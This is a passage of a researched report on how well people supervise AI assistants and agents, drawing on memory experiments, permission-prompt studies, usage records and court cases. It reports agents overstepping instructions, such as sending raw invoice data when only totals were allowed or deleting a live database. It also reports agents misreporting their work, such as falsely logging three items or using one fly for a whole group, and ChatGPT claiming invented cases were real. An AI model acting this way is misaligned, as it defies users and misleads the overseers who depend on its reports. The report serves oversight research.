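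PersistBench tested 18 models on questions about stored beliefs. The median failure rate was about 97%, and even the best model, GPT-5.2, failed on 59%. But the researchers had searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use. They also asked each question three times and counted the question as a failure if any answer was bad. The share of GPT-5.2's individual answers that were bad must therefore lie between about 26%, if it was equally likely to fail on every question (1 − 0.74³ ≈ 0.59), and 59%, if it always failed on some questions and never on the others.

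Bensal and colleagues simulated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception, then asked a model about the same subject later. They counted how often the model dropped an answer it had got right without any context and adopted the user's error.

| What GPT-5.2 received | Adopted the error: science and medicine | Adopted the error: moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| The full earlier conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
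| Memories from one of three commercial systems | 2.6% to 3.7% | 18.1% to 41.2% |

The full conversation contained the same misconception but did much less harm. It also included the assistant's replies, which extraction often discards. With Mem0, models adopted the user's moral error 43.7% of the time if the assistant had supported it in the earlier conversation, and almost as often (42.1%) if the assistant had criticised it. If the user had accepted the criticism, the rate was 6.9%. Replacing Mem0's extracts with a summary of what both sides had said cut GPT-5.2's rate from 41.0% to 12.8%. In the tenant's case, an assistant might have replied in March that many leases require 60 days and that the tenant should check, but the stored memory could include the tenant's guess without that advice.

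The small effect on science questions is only partly reassuring, because GPT-5.2 could already answer most of them correctly and so had a basis for rejecting the user's mistake. It has no such basis when a tenant makes a mistake about a lease, since its only information about that lease comes from the tenant. In the same tests, accurate memories often corrected a model's own errors, so ignoring memory altogether would leave some of those errors uncorrected.

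### Who had the idea?

People also lose track of where information came from. According to the source monitoring framework, the leading theory of these errors, people infer a memory's source from its qualities, such as what they saw, where and when it happened, how they felt, and how much mental work it took. A tenant who remembers squinting at small print at the kitchen table can infer that the figure came from the lease. When such clues are missing or could fit several sources, people rely on how familiar the information feels or how easily it comes to mind.

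A chatbot leaves few clues to help people remember which ideas came from it. Its sentences appear on the same screen and in the same session as the user's, and may sound like something the user would write. If a person then develops the chatbot's idea, they will remember working on it and may take that as a sign that the idea was theirs. The framework therefore predicts that people will be most confused about where an idea came from when they and the chatbot both worked on it.

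In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested whether 184 people could remember which ideas and sentences they had produced with AI. Each person proposed five brief solutions to each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and then wrote a sentence about each solution. They used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, and had to paste in its words when they did. About a week later, they saw the sentences again, mixed with new ones. If they remembered working on a solution, they said whether they had come up with the idea and written the sentence alone or with AI support.

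| Idea | Sentence | Correct about the idea's source | Correct about the sentence's source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Own | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Own | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

People who had written their own sentence about the chatbot's idea usually claimed the idea as their own. They identified its source correctly only 37.7% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

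Writing style may explain part of this pattern. The test showed people the sentence but not the original idea, and 58% said that style sometimes helped them decide. A person who recognised their own style might assume that the idea was theirs too. That assumption would be right only when the work wasn't shared, so the better results for all-AI work don't prove that people remembered it better. The researchers estimate that people remembered the source of only 39% of the ideas they recognised and guessed the rest.

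When participants had written up the chatbot's idea, their confidence about its source averaged 80.0 out of 100, only about five points lower than for work that was entirely their own. They were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Overall, they overestimated their accuracy by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

The experiment concerned credit for ideas, which participants had little reason to track. They might better remember where they learned something that could cost them a month's rent. But they spent more than an hour on the tasks, and so gave them much more attention than most people give a passing remark from a chatbot.

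### Details that were never there

A chatbot can also change what people think they learned from another source. In a 2025 experiment called *Slip Through the Chat*, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 180 people read an article. Some then read a summary of it, others discussed it with a chatbot, and a control group did neither. The summary and the chatbot each had an honest version and a misleading one that mixed false details with true ones. The misleading summary increased false memories of the article, and the misleading chatbot increased them more.

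People may have made a source-monitoring error, attributing the chatbot's details to the article because the details concerned the same subject and came soon afterwards. Taking part in a conversation may have made the details more memorable, or the conversation may simply have lasted longer. The researchers had set the chatbot up to mislead, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary errors have this effect. But a reader who forms such a false memory may feel no need to reread the article, just as the pilots who "remembered" cues that never appeared would have felt that their instruments had confirmed the fire.

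### When the assistant and the user confirm each other

These two kinds of memory can reinforce each other's mistakes. The tenant guesses 30 days, and the assistant stores the guess as a fact and repeats it. A week later the tenant remembers the figure but not the source, and assumes it came from the lease. The tenant then tells the assistant, this time without "I think", that the lease requires 30 days. The assistant now has two matching entries, and its answers match what the tenant remembers.

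That agreement provides no evidence, because it all comes from one guess. Suppose the notice period could only be 30 or 60 days, each equally likely, and the tenant's guesses about such things are wrong 30% of the time. If the assistant were an independent source with the same error rate, the chance that both were wrong when they agreed would be 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.7²), or about 16%. A tenant who mistakes the repeated guess for a second source will therefore put the risk of error at about 16% when it is still 30%. The radiologists who treated an AI's reading of the same X-ray as independent evidence made a similar mistake.

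We know of no study that follows a claim through this whole loop, so we don't know how often it happens. If it does happen, calibrated trust in AI won't protect the user, because that trust applies only to claims the user knows came from an AI. A tenant who always checks what an assistant says about money could still fail to check the 30 days against the lease, believing that the figure came from the lease.

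## Experiments on people supervising AI agents

AI agents act for their users by running commands, editing files and sending messages. If an assistant gives a tenant the wrong notice period, the tenant can still read the lease before writing to the landlord. An agent could write the letter itself and ask the tenant only to approve sending it. One task can involve dozens of actions, most of them harmless, and the rare harmful one may look much like the rest.

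*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to check agents while they work, because some actions are irreversible and reviewing the finished output misses errors. But permission prompts often give them little to check. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

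An agent can sometimes break a user's instruction even though no single step looks wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name are both fine, so to see the problem, the user has to remember the instruction and know what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

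### One dangerous command per session

In Anthropic's August 2026 study, one permission prompt in each of 1,053 testers' coding sessions showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers, professionals hired through a research vendor, knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only the prompt's text had changed, so approving it did no harm.

The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands. An automated check, in which an AI model reviews each action instead of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

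| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the tester and the check, 110 would have got through, compared with 116 for the check alone. The testers blocked about 15% of the commands that the check caught but only 5% of those it missed, where a second opinion would have been most useful.

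The comparison leaves out false alarms, because Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the check blocked. Other data suggest that the check rarely blocks harmless commands. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that an earlier version had wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. The company also wrote that for someone who carefully approves every action, switching to the check is "arguably a regression". The August study doesn't contradict this, since few of its testers seem to have been that careful.

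The testers also had little reason to be careful, because they worked in an environment set up for the study, where a destructive command would have destroyed nothing of theirs. The loss L in the checking inequality was close to zero, so approving prompts unread may have been sensible. Developers might check more carefully when their own files are at risk. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than developers are in their normal work.

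Anthropic was also testing its own product, and published the result to explain why it was making the automated check the default. It doesn't say how it chose the dangerous commands. If they resembled the commands it had designed the check to catch, the comparison was biased towards the check.

About 17% of testers blocked the dangerous command when it came early in a session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts. This drop is probably not due to chance. Even if only 100 testers met the command that late, the 95% confidence interval around 5% would run from about 2% to 11%, still below 17%. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised the position of the command. Even if it did, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. A fairer comparison would use only testers who eventually passed 50 prompts, and give some of them the dangerous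 command early and others late.

The decline also explains little of the failure. If the testers had kept blocking 17% of commands, they would have blocked about 179 instead of 143 and still approved 874.

### When bad actions are common

People block far more bad actions when there are many to find. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people with no software background supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. One group of 34 had to approve or deny each of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Hossain and colleagues gave 20 volunteers an ordinary approval prompt for each of 12 actions, half of them unsafe.

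| Study | Share of actions that were bad | Bad actions blocked | Harmless actions approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Yan | 39% | 59.6% | 94.1% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 50% | 45.0% | 91.7% |

scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports results from a browser game about approving an agent's commands. Over 40,000 plays, players missed about one threat in three, even though people playing such a game expect threats.

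The low-prevalence effect would produce this pattern, but the studies also differ in participants, tasks and stakes. An experimenter could isolate the effect by giving similar people the same dangerous commands and varying only the number of harmless ones in between.

Some of the approvals in these studies had little to do with attention. In Yan's study, 88% of the group approved a phone call to the airport that nobody had asked for, but only 21% approved a public post saying the user was travelling. Many of those who approved the call may have thought it was a good idea.

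In other cases, people lacked the information they needed. Hossain and colleagues gave more information to other groups of 20 people. Reviewers approved 55% of unsafe actions with the ordinary prompt, 43% when it also showed the exact details of the action, and 33% when they could also see the user's instructions and a log of the earlier steps. Approval of harmless actions fell only from 92% to 88%, so the extra information mostly helped people distinguish unsafe actions from harmless ones. However, the typical decision took 39 seconds with the log and 16 seconds without it. At that rate, 100 prompts would take over an hour instead of 27 minutes, and a busy developer might well skip the log.

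### Looking active and checking effectively

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found in *Looks Fine to Me* that people supervising AI agents can do a lot of checking and still miss a problem.

The researchers first interviewed 12 regular AI users about times when they had accepted output without evaluating it. Some had done so deliberately, and one called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Others realised only afterwards that they hadn't checked, for example when an AI turned out to have cited an article that didn't exist. Users could be as careless in a long exchange as in a short one if they only sent replies like "this did not work, fix this".

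In the experiment that followed, 36 people each used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In another two it had a silent defect, meaning that it broke a requirement but passed the study's automatic tests. In the remaining two it failed those tests visibly, and a comment explained the problem. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functionality.

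Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). The paper doesn't give a comparable rate for the visible failures, but it reports that people readily identified them, and participants were supposed to hand in a task only after it passed the tests. The paper also doesn't report how often people suspected a defect in correct code.

The researchers distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do, such as reading the code, running it or questioning the agent. Effective oversight is whether they find and fix the defect.

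In one task, the agent's code added up a gym member's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the example supplied with the task would not necessarily reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. The researchers traced where each of the 43 unresolved defects slipped through:

| What the participant did | Unresolved defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required tests alone | 6 |
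| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but unrelated problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

An activity log would therefore show some extra checking for 37 of the 43. Some participants asked the agent to check its own code, which looks like oversight but doesn't verify the code.

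Participants' confidence was no better a guide to whether they had fixed a defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 79% of the silent defects they failed to fix. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative. Sixteen people fixed only one of the two silent defects, and on average they rated themselves 0.9 points more thorough on the task where they fixed it. But these ratings were useful only for comparing the same person's work across tasks, because people who generally rated themselves as thorough did not check more than others.

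Successful participants also spent more of their time not typing (62%, compared with about 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. They took almost twice as long (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8), although finding and fixing a defect itself takes time. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably predict who would succeed.

Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. They were no more likely to make extra checks in the last three tasks, but they recognised the defect more often. One participant began to suspect "a trap in the questions" after failing a task that had seemed to go well. Practice may also have contributed to the improvement.

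A visible failure may also have made people more alert, though only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks involved only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

### Finding errors in an agent's record

Many agents record their steps so that people can review the work afterwards. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

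In the first experiment, participants gave the agent tasks and supervised it. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Of 12 completed attempts, 10 ended in a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. On another task, according to the record, the agent had added three items to a food order. The participant believed this, but the basket contained two.

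In the second study, participants judged finished answers using three kinds of summary. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, they recognized only 39% of the wrong answers as wrong. With a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they recognized 65%, though the tasks differed between summaries. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still carry out a step incorrectly.

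In the third study, which built on the list, participants judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using either the ordinary record or a new display that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant step. They were right 73% of the time with the ordinary record and 77% with the new display, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The averages in the paper imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers in both conditions, so the two extra correct judgements came from accepting right answers.

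With the new display, people rejected wrong answers about 40 seconds faster. But when people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a 7-point scale. The display put a green tick next to each requirement the agent had recorded as complete, even when the agent was wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that these ticks may have contributed to the false confidence.

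Supervising an agent can still improve results. In 14 of 16 tasks in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people fell for manipulative web designs less often when they supervised an agent than when they worked alone. Yet they noticed fewer of these designs when supervising, partly because they were busy following the agent's actions.

### Fatigue, habit, skill or inference?

The reviewers in these studies may have missed problems because they were tired, had stopped noticing a familiar prompt, lacked the skill, or had good reason to expect no harm after a long run without any.

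Practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) named fatigue as one factor in how closely they monitor an agent. But fatigue can't explain most of the misses here. Grunde-McLaughlin's participants missed nearly half of the wrong answers in a one-hour session with only eight to judge. Dissanayake's participants improved in the second half, even as their physiological arousal fell. In another of Yan's groups, an automated filter cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10 but still showed people all seven bad actions. They blocked 54% of these, no more than the group that answered every prompt. These sessions were too short to show much about the effects of a full working day.

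Skill matters when the defect is subtle. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Skill may matter less in Anthropic's study, where the commands were supposed to be clearly dangerous. Anthropic could have tested this by showing the testers the same commands afterwards and asking which they would block.

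Anthropic's study can't separate the other explanations, but its records of how often testers blocked harmless prompts might narrow them down. Suppose testers blocked 3% of harmless prompts early in a session. If they still blocked 3% later, while their blocking of dangerous commands fell from 17% to 5%, they had become worse at telling the two apart, as tired people might. If they had stopped reading about 70% of the prompts they used to read, as habituation suggests, both rates would fall by the same proportion, and they would block about 0.9% of harmless prompts. If they could still tell the two apart as well as before but had become more reluctant to block anything, the standard statistical model of detection predicts they would block about 0.5%. The last two figures are so close that distinguishing them would take thousands of late prompts.

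An experiment could separate the explanations more directly by changing the conditions halfway through a session. A rest should help reviewers who are tired, and changing how the prompt looks should help those who have stopped noticing it. Reviewers who have inferred that the commands are safe should check more carefully if they are told that dangerous ones have become more common. Those who can't recognise a dangerous command should gain little from any of these changes.

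A developer who approves a prompt unread may still be overseeing the agent in other ways. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. These developers also restricted agents in advance, planned with them, watched them work and reviewed the results. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis for future studies, that developers who watch an agent's output and interrupt when needed review its requests less closely. A developer who works on a backed-up copy of the code may have good reason to approve most prompts unread, but the backup wouldn't help if the agent asked to send a customer list to a stranger.

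## Usage records, surveys and documented failures

A log of approvals looks the same whether the developer was careless or was working on a backed-up copy where little could go wrong. Evidence from outside the laboratory usually has this problem, because nobody has planted errors and counted how many of them people caught. But it does come from people doing their own work, with real files, clients and patients at stake.

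### Approvals in Claude Code

Usage records show what large numbers of people did when nobody was testing them, but not what they read, and only rarely which decisions were right.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. The approval rate alone could reflect either careful or careless users, but if users accepted whatever the assistant proposed, they would approve nearly every plan too. Something about the prompts must therefore explain the difference. The prompts may be mostly harmless, too technical to judge, or so frequent that people stop reading them.

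Part of the difference, though, arises because a plan covers a whole task and a prompt covers one step. If a user rejects 3% of prompts at random, the chance of rejecting at least one of 16 is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or 39%, the same as the rejection rate for plans. Real rejections probably cluster in a few tasks, which would lower that figure. Still, a user who objects to one part of a plan has to reject all of it, so we would expect users to reject a larger share of plans than of prompts even if they read both equally carefully.

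Users' settings are better evidence that many don't think prompts are worth answering. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions start with prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules allowed a program such as Python, which is nearly the same as allowing everything, because a Python script can delete files or send them elsewhere. Some users may have thought they were approving one harmless program.

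These choices also affect the 97% approval rate, because it doesn't count sessions without prompts and so leaves out the users with the least patience for them. People who silence routine commands should also see prompts that are more often worth rejecting. Yet the approval rate was 97% in August 2026, compared with the 93% that Anthropic reported in March. The agent may have improved in between, or the company may have counted differently.

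Anthropic also had an AI model check for actual harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting data from a live database. Of those with the automated check, 2.4% did. So manual approval does let serious harm through, but these figures are weak evidence that the automated check is safer. Users chose their own mode, and the percentages depend on how many sessions were flagged in each mode. For example, if each mode produced 10 harmful sessions, but the safety systems flagged 159 sessions with manual approval and 417 with the automated check, the percentages would be 6.3% and 2.4%.

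### Drug alerts and browser warnings

Clinicians can reread a patient's hospital notes and judge whether a doctor was right to ignore a software warning. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and drugs that interact badly, and doctors can usually override these warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. Across them, doctors overrode 46% to 96% of alerts, and reviewers judged 29% to 100% of the overrides appropriate. Reviewers usually approved of overriding allergy alerts, which doctors commonly did because the patient had already taken the drug safely. They were much less likely to approve when the alert concerned an elderly patient.

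Three studies illustrate how little one can learn from an override rate alone. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covered drug-interaction alerts in American primary care, and *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covered alerts about drugs and kidney function. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) examined 20 kinds of alert that doctors in a Seoul emergency department often overrode.

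| Alerts | Share overridden | Reviewed overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interactions, primary care | 60% | 68% (338 of 496) |
| Kidney function, outpatients | 78% | 29% (85 of 289) |
| Often-overridden alerts, Seoul | 93% | 96% (340 of 355) |

The doctors in Seoul overrode the most alerts and were nearly always right to, because most of the alerts were useless. The primary care practices had already screened out many unimportant alerts. The samples also differ, because the 496 overrides reviewed in primary care came from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, while Park and colleagues chose alerts they expected to be irrelevant.

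The detailed results from Seoul are less reassuring:

| | Doctor heeded the alert | Doctor overrode it | Response unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant alerts (28) | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Irrelevant alerts (354) | 8 | 340 | 6 |

Reviewers judged 92.4% of the doctors' responses appropriate, but ignoring every alert would have been appropriate 92.7% of the time, because 354 of the alerts were irrelevant. The doctors heeded 46% of relevant alerts and only about 2% of irrelevant ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. They still overrode more than half of the relevant alerts. The reviewers agreed only moderately about which alerts were relevant, so these figures are approximate.

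A log can also overstate how often people comply. The hospital's software recorded that doctors heeded 182 of the 382 alerts. The researchers read the patients' notes and found that doctors had often reordered the same drug within 48 hours. Their final figures imply that this happened in about 155 of the 182 cases.

Many people in technology assume that repeated alerts wear people down. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, the Amazon security executive Eric Brandwine compares people who approve an agent's actions to nurses who hear constant false alarms. He expects them to do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly" a poor one. He offers no data, but in the kidney study, prescribers who triggered more than 20 kidney alerts in three years overrode 90.5% of them, compared with an average of 70% for the rest. Twenty alerts in three years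 is few, although the same software produced nearly 50 times as many alerts of all kinds. Doctors who often prescribe these drugs may also override more alerts because they know more about when one matters.

How firm the software's alerts are may matter as much as how often they appear. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54% and reminders stopped 1%. The hospital used firmer alerts for more serious problems, so doctors may have been responding partly to the seriousness of the problem.

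Browser warnings show that people don't click through everything. Records from Chrome and Firefox users in 2013 covered about 25 million warnings:

| Warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site may contain malicious software | 7% | 23% |
| Site may be trying to steal passwords | 9% | 18% |
| Site's identity can't be confirmed | 33% | 70% |

The records didn't show which sites were dangerous, so nobody could review these decisions as the hospital researchers did. A harmless but badly configured site can trigger the third warning, so some of the people who clicked through were probably right to do so.

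The two browsers also counted warnings differently, because Firefox could remember a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked again at every visit. If someone leaves one suspicious site and visits another four times despite the warning, Firefox shows two warnings and records a click-through rate of 50%, while Chrome shows five and records 80%. Claude Code's "don't ask again" button also prevents repeat prompts, so the approval rate could greatly understate the share of commands that run without anyone reading them.

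### What people say about checking

Surveys can cover many occupations and record people's reasons for checking AI output or not. But the answers depend on whether people remember checking and what they count as a check.

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*. The participants described 936 tasks they had used AI for and said they had thought critically about 555 of them (59%). Each extra point of confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, on a 5-point scale, was associated with half the odds of reporting critical thinking. For example, if a worker with middling confidence in the AI had a 60% chance of reporting it, the same worker with the highest confidence would have a 27% chance. Each extra point of confidence in their own ability was associated with about 30% higher odds.

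Pyae's survey, by contrast, found almost no correlation between trusting chatbots and checking them. The two results are fairly easy to reconcile, because Pyae asked about trust in general. Lee and colleagues also measured general trust in AI, which made no difference once they allowed for confidence about the particular task. Someone wary of chatbots may still send an AI-written email unread because they think chatbots are good at emails. Causation could also run the other way, since a worker who checks the AI's figures and finds mistakes will lose confidence in its arithmetic.

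Lee and colleagues define critical thinking more broadly than verification, to include deciding on a goal or rewording a prompt. In written answers, 114 of the 319 workers described comparing output with outside sources or their own knowledge, and 23 described checking the references the AI supplied. Others may have checked without mentioning it.

The reasons people gave for not thinking critically correspond closely to the terms of the checking inequality. Some trusted the AI to get the task right (83 people), so they thought an error unlikely. Some couldn't judge the output (58), so a check would probably not have found an error. Others thought the task trivial (55) or lacked the time (44). A sales representative who risked dismissal for missing a daily quota had little time to think about results. A marketing writer left verification to another part of the team. A pharmacist did double-check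 a professional document, because a mistake could have led to suspension. These explanations are plausible, but people gave them afterwards and may not know why they skipped a check.

Pyae's 2026 survey asked 153 frequent chatbot users which kinds of output they always verify and let them choose several. About 68% chose facts, 52% chose numbers and 48% chose work. Only 13 people (8.5%) said they rarely verify output, which is the most reassuring survey figure. But nearly half didn't claim to check numbers every time, although mathematical mistakes were among the most common reasons respondents gave for doubting a chatbot.

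When researchers record behaviour, they usually see less checking than this. In *The Decision to Verify*, 63 of 199 participants (32%) never opened an ordinary website to check an answer. Ouyang and Narechania recorded students' mouse activity and found that they clicked at most about 12% of references. The contrast is similar for agents. Two thirds of Pyae's respondents said they prefer to approve a chatbot's automatic actions beforehand, yet a quarter of Claude Code sessions start with approvals switched off.

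These comparisons involve different people and tasks, so they don't prove that survey respondents exaggerate. A survey respondent may be thinking of a tax form, while a participant in an experiment may be answering a trivia question that doesn't matter to them. People may also count weak checks as checking. Some of Dissanayake's programmers only reran the supplied example, and could truthfully have said they had tested the code. A better study would ask people how often they check, then record the same people's checking for a month.

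### The fly that stood in for the rest

Fieldwork can show in detail how a check succeeds or fails, but not how often. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, describes a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on routine research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to calculate an average for each fly, then average those figures across the group.

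The agent produced a tidy file with figures within the permitted margin of error, and the scientists at first thought it had succeeded. When they reviewed its steps, they found it had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average. The work would have passed a check of the final figures, but the same method could have given a badly wrong answer with a different fly.

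The laboratory caught this because testing agents was its job and its scientists knew what the steps should have been. Their quick checks could still miss errors. For a task on how flies walk, the lead researcher first looked at a graph to see whether the left and right legs alternated, as they should. The graph would reveal if the agent had tracked the wrong thing, but it would still look plausible if the agent had shifted every label by one video frame. This shift can happen when data moves between a programming language that starts counting at 0 and one that starts at 1.

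Reviewing every step can also take far longer than the task seems to justify. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents answered a question about which two presidential birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a person would need half an hour just to read them.

### Invented citations in court

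Documented failures often come with an official record of what a person could have checked, and sometimes of why they didn't. They can't show how common such failures are, because most become known only when somebody notices them, and they leave out everyone who found the AI's mistake in time.

The longest list, Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, concerns court filings. It collects decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI invented, usually citations. The list had 129 cases in about May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content in at least 129 documented court cases* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it had reached 2,184 cases, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill.

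That is a 17-fold increase in under a year and a half. More people now use AI to write filings, and judges and opposing lawyers have learned to look for invented cases, so the increase doesn't mean that lawyers became 17 times as careless. We can't calculate a failure rate because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI.

*Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 ruling by a federal judge in New York, is an unusually well-documented case. A lawyer for a passenger suing the airline over an injury used ChatGPT to research a brief, which cited six decisions that didn't exist. Anyone with a complete legal database could have discovered this. The lawyer looked for one of the decisions in his firm's limited database and, when he couldn't find it, supposed that it might be unpublished or hard to access. He also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and it replied that it was. He told the court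 he had believed the site "could not possibly be fabricating cases on its own".

The lawyer therefore had evidence against the AI's answer and explained it away, which fits what Jovchevski and colleagues call strong automation bias. Asking ChatGPT about its own answer didn't verify it. A second lawyer signed the brief without reading the decisions, but he did so because he trusted a colleague of many years rather than the AI. The airline's lawyers discovered the problem when they couldn't find the cases. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the invented decisions after the court questioned them. The first lawyer's explanation should be treated with some caution, because an honest misunderstanding was also the most favourable account he could have given.

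Sometimes the record doesn't establish that AI was involved. In *State v. Smith*, decided in December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a criminal appeal. The lawyer admitted checking too little, denied using generative AI for that part of the brief, and couldn't explain where the citations came from. The court didn't determine their origin either. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), a public tracker of AI failures listed the case anyway and recorded generative AI as the system responsible.

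Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) reports that journalists found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales that year. In one, a barrister based an argument on a ruling that an AI had invented. In another, a police officer asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn interviews with a mother into the most tear-jerking victim statement it could. The second case wasn't mainly a failure to check, because the officer got what they had asked for and checking the output against the request would have found nothing wrong.

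People can also rely on an AI without deciding to use one. A Guardian report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) describes a senior Crown prosecutor who cited a nonexistent case to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the citation came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. The report also says that most such errors that year came from people representing themselves, who may not know where to find a judgment or how to read one.

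Selection also affects which kinds of error appear in these lists. An opposing lawyer can discover an invented case with one search, but has to read a real case to discover that a brief misdescribes it. Suppose AI tools put 100 invented cases and 400 misdescribed ones into court filings, and opponents catch half of the invented cases and 5% of the misdescribed ones. The record will contain 50 inventions and 20 misdescriptions, so inventions will look like the main problem even though they are only a fifth of the errors. Misdescriptions can also remain after a lawyer corrects a brief. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but left the false statements of law in the brief.

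### A consultancy report and a test car

Invented references also reached the Australian government. In July 2025, its employment department published a review of the automated system that penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. The review, which the department had commissioned from the consultancy Deloitte for about A$440,000, cited academic works that didn't exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October, Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee and issued a corrected version, in which it disclosed that it had used GPT-4o for part of the work. The department said the recommendations hadn't changed.

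Checking a library catalogue and the published judgment would have exposed the errors. Deloitte evidently didn't check these references properly before delivering the review, and the department didn't catch the errors before publishing it. The public record doesn't explain why. One guess is that each assumed checking was the other's job. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, noticed that the review credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of. He might not have noticed if he hadn't known the supposed author.

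A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, provides better evidence about attention. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. The operator had been looking at a phone and looked up about a second before the car hit her. The operator only needed to watch the road ahead, and the Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

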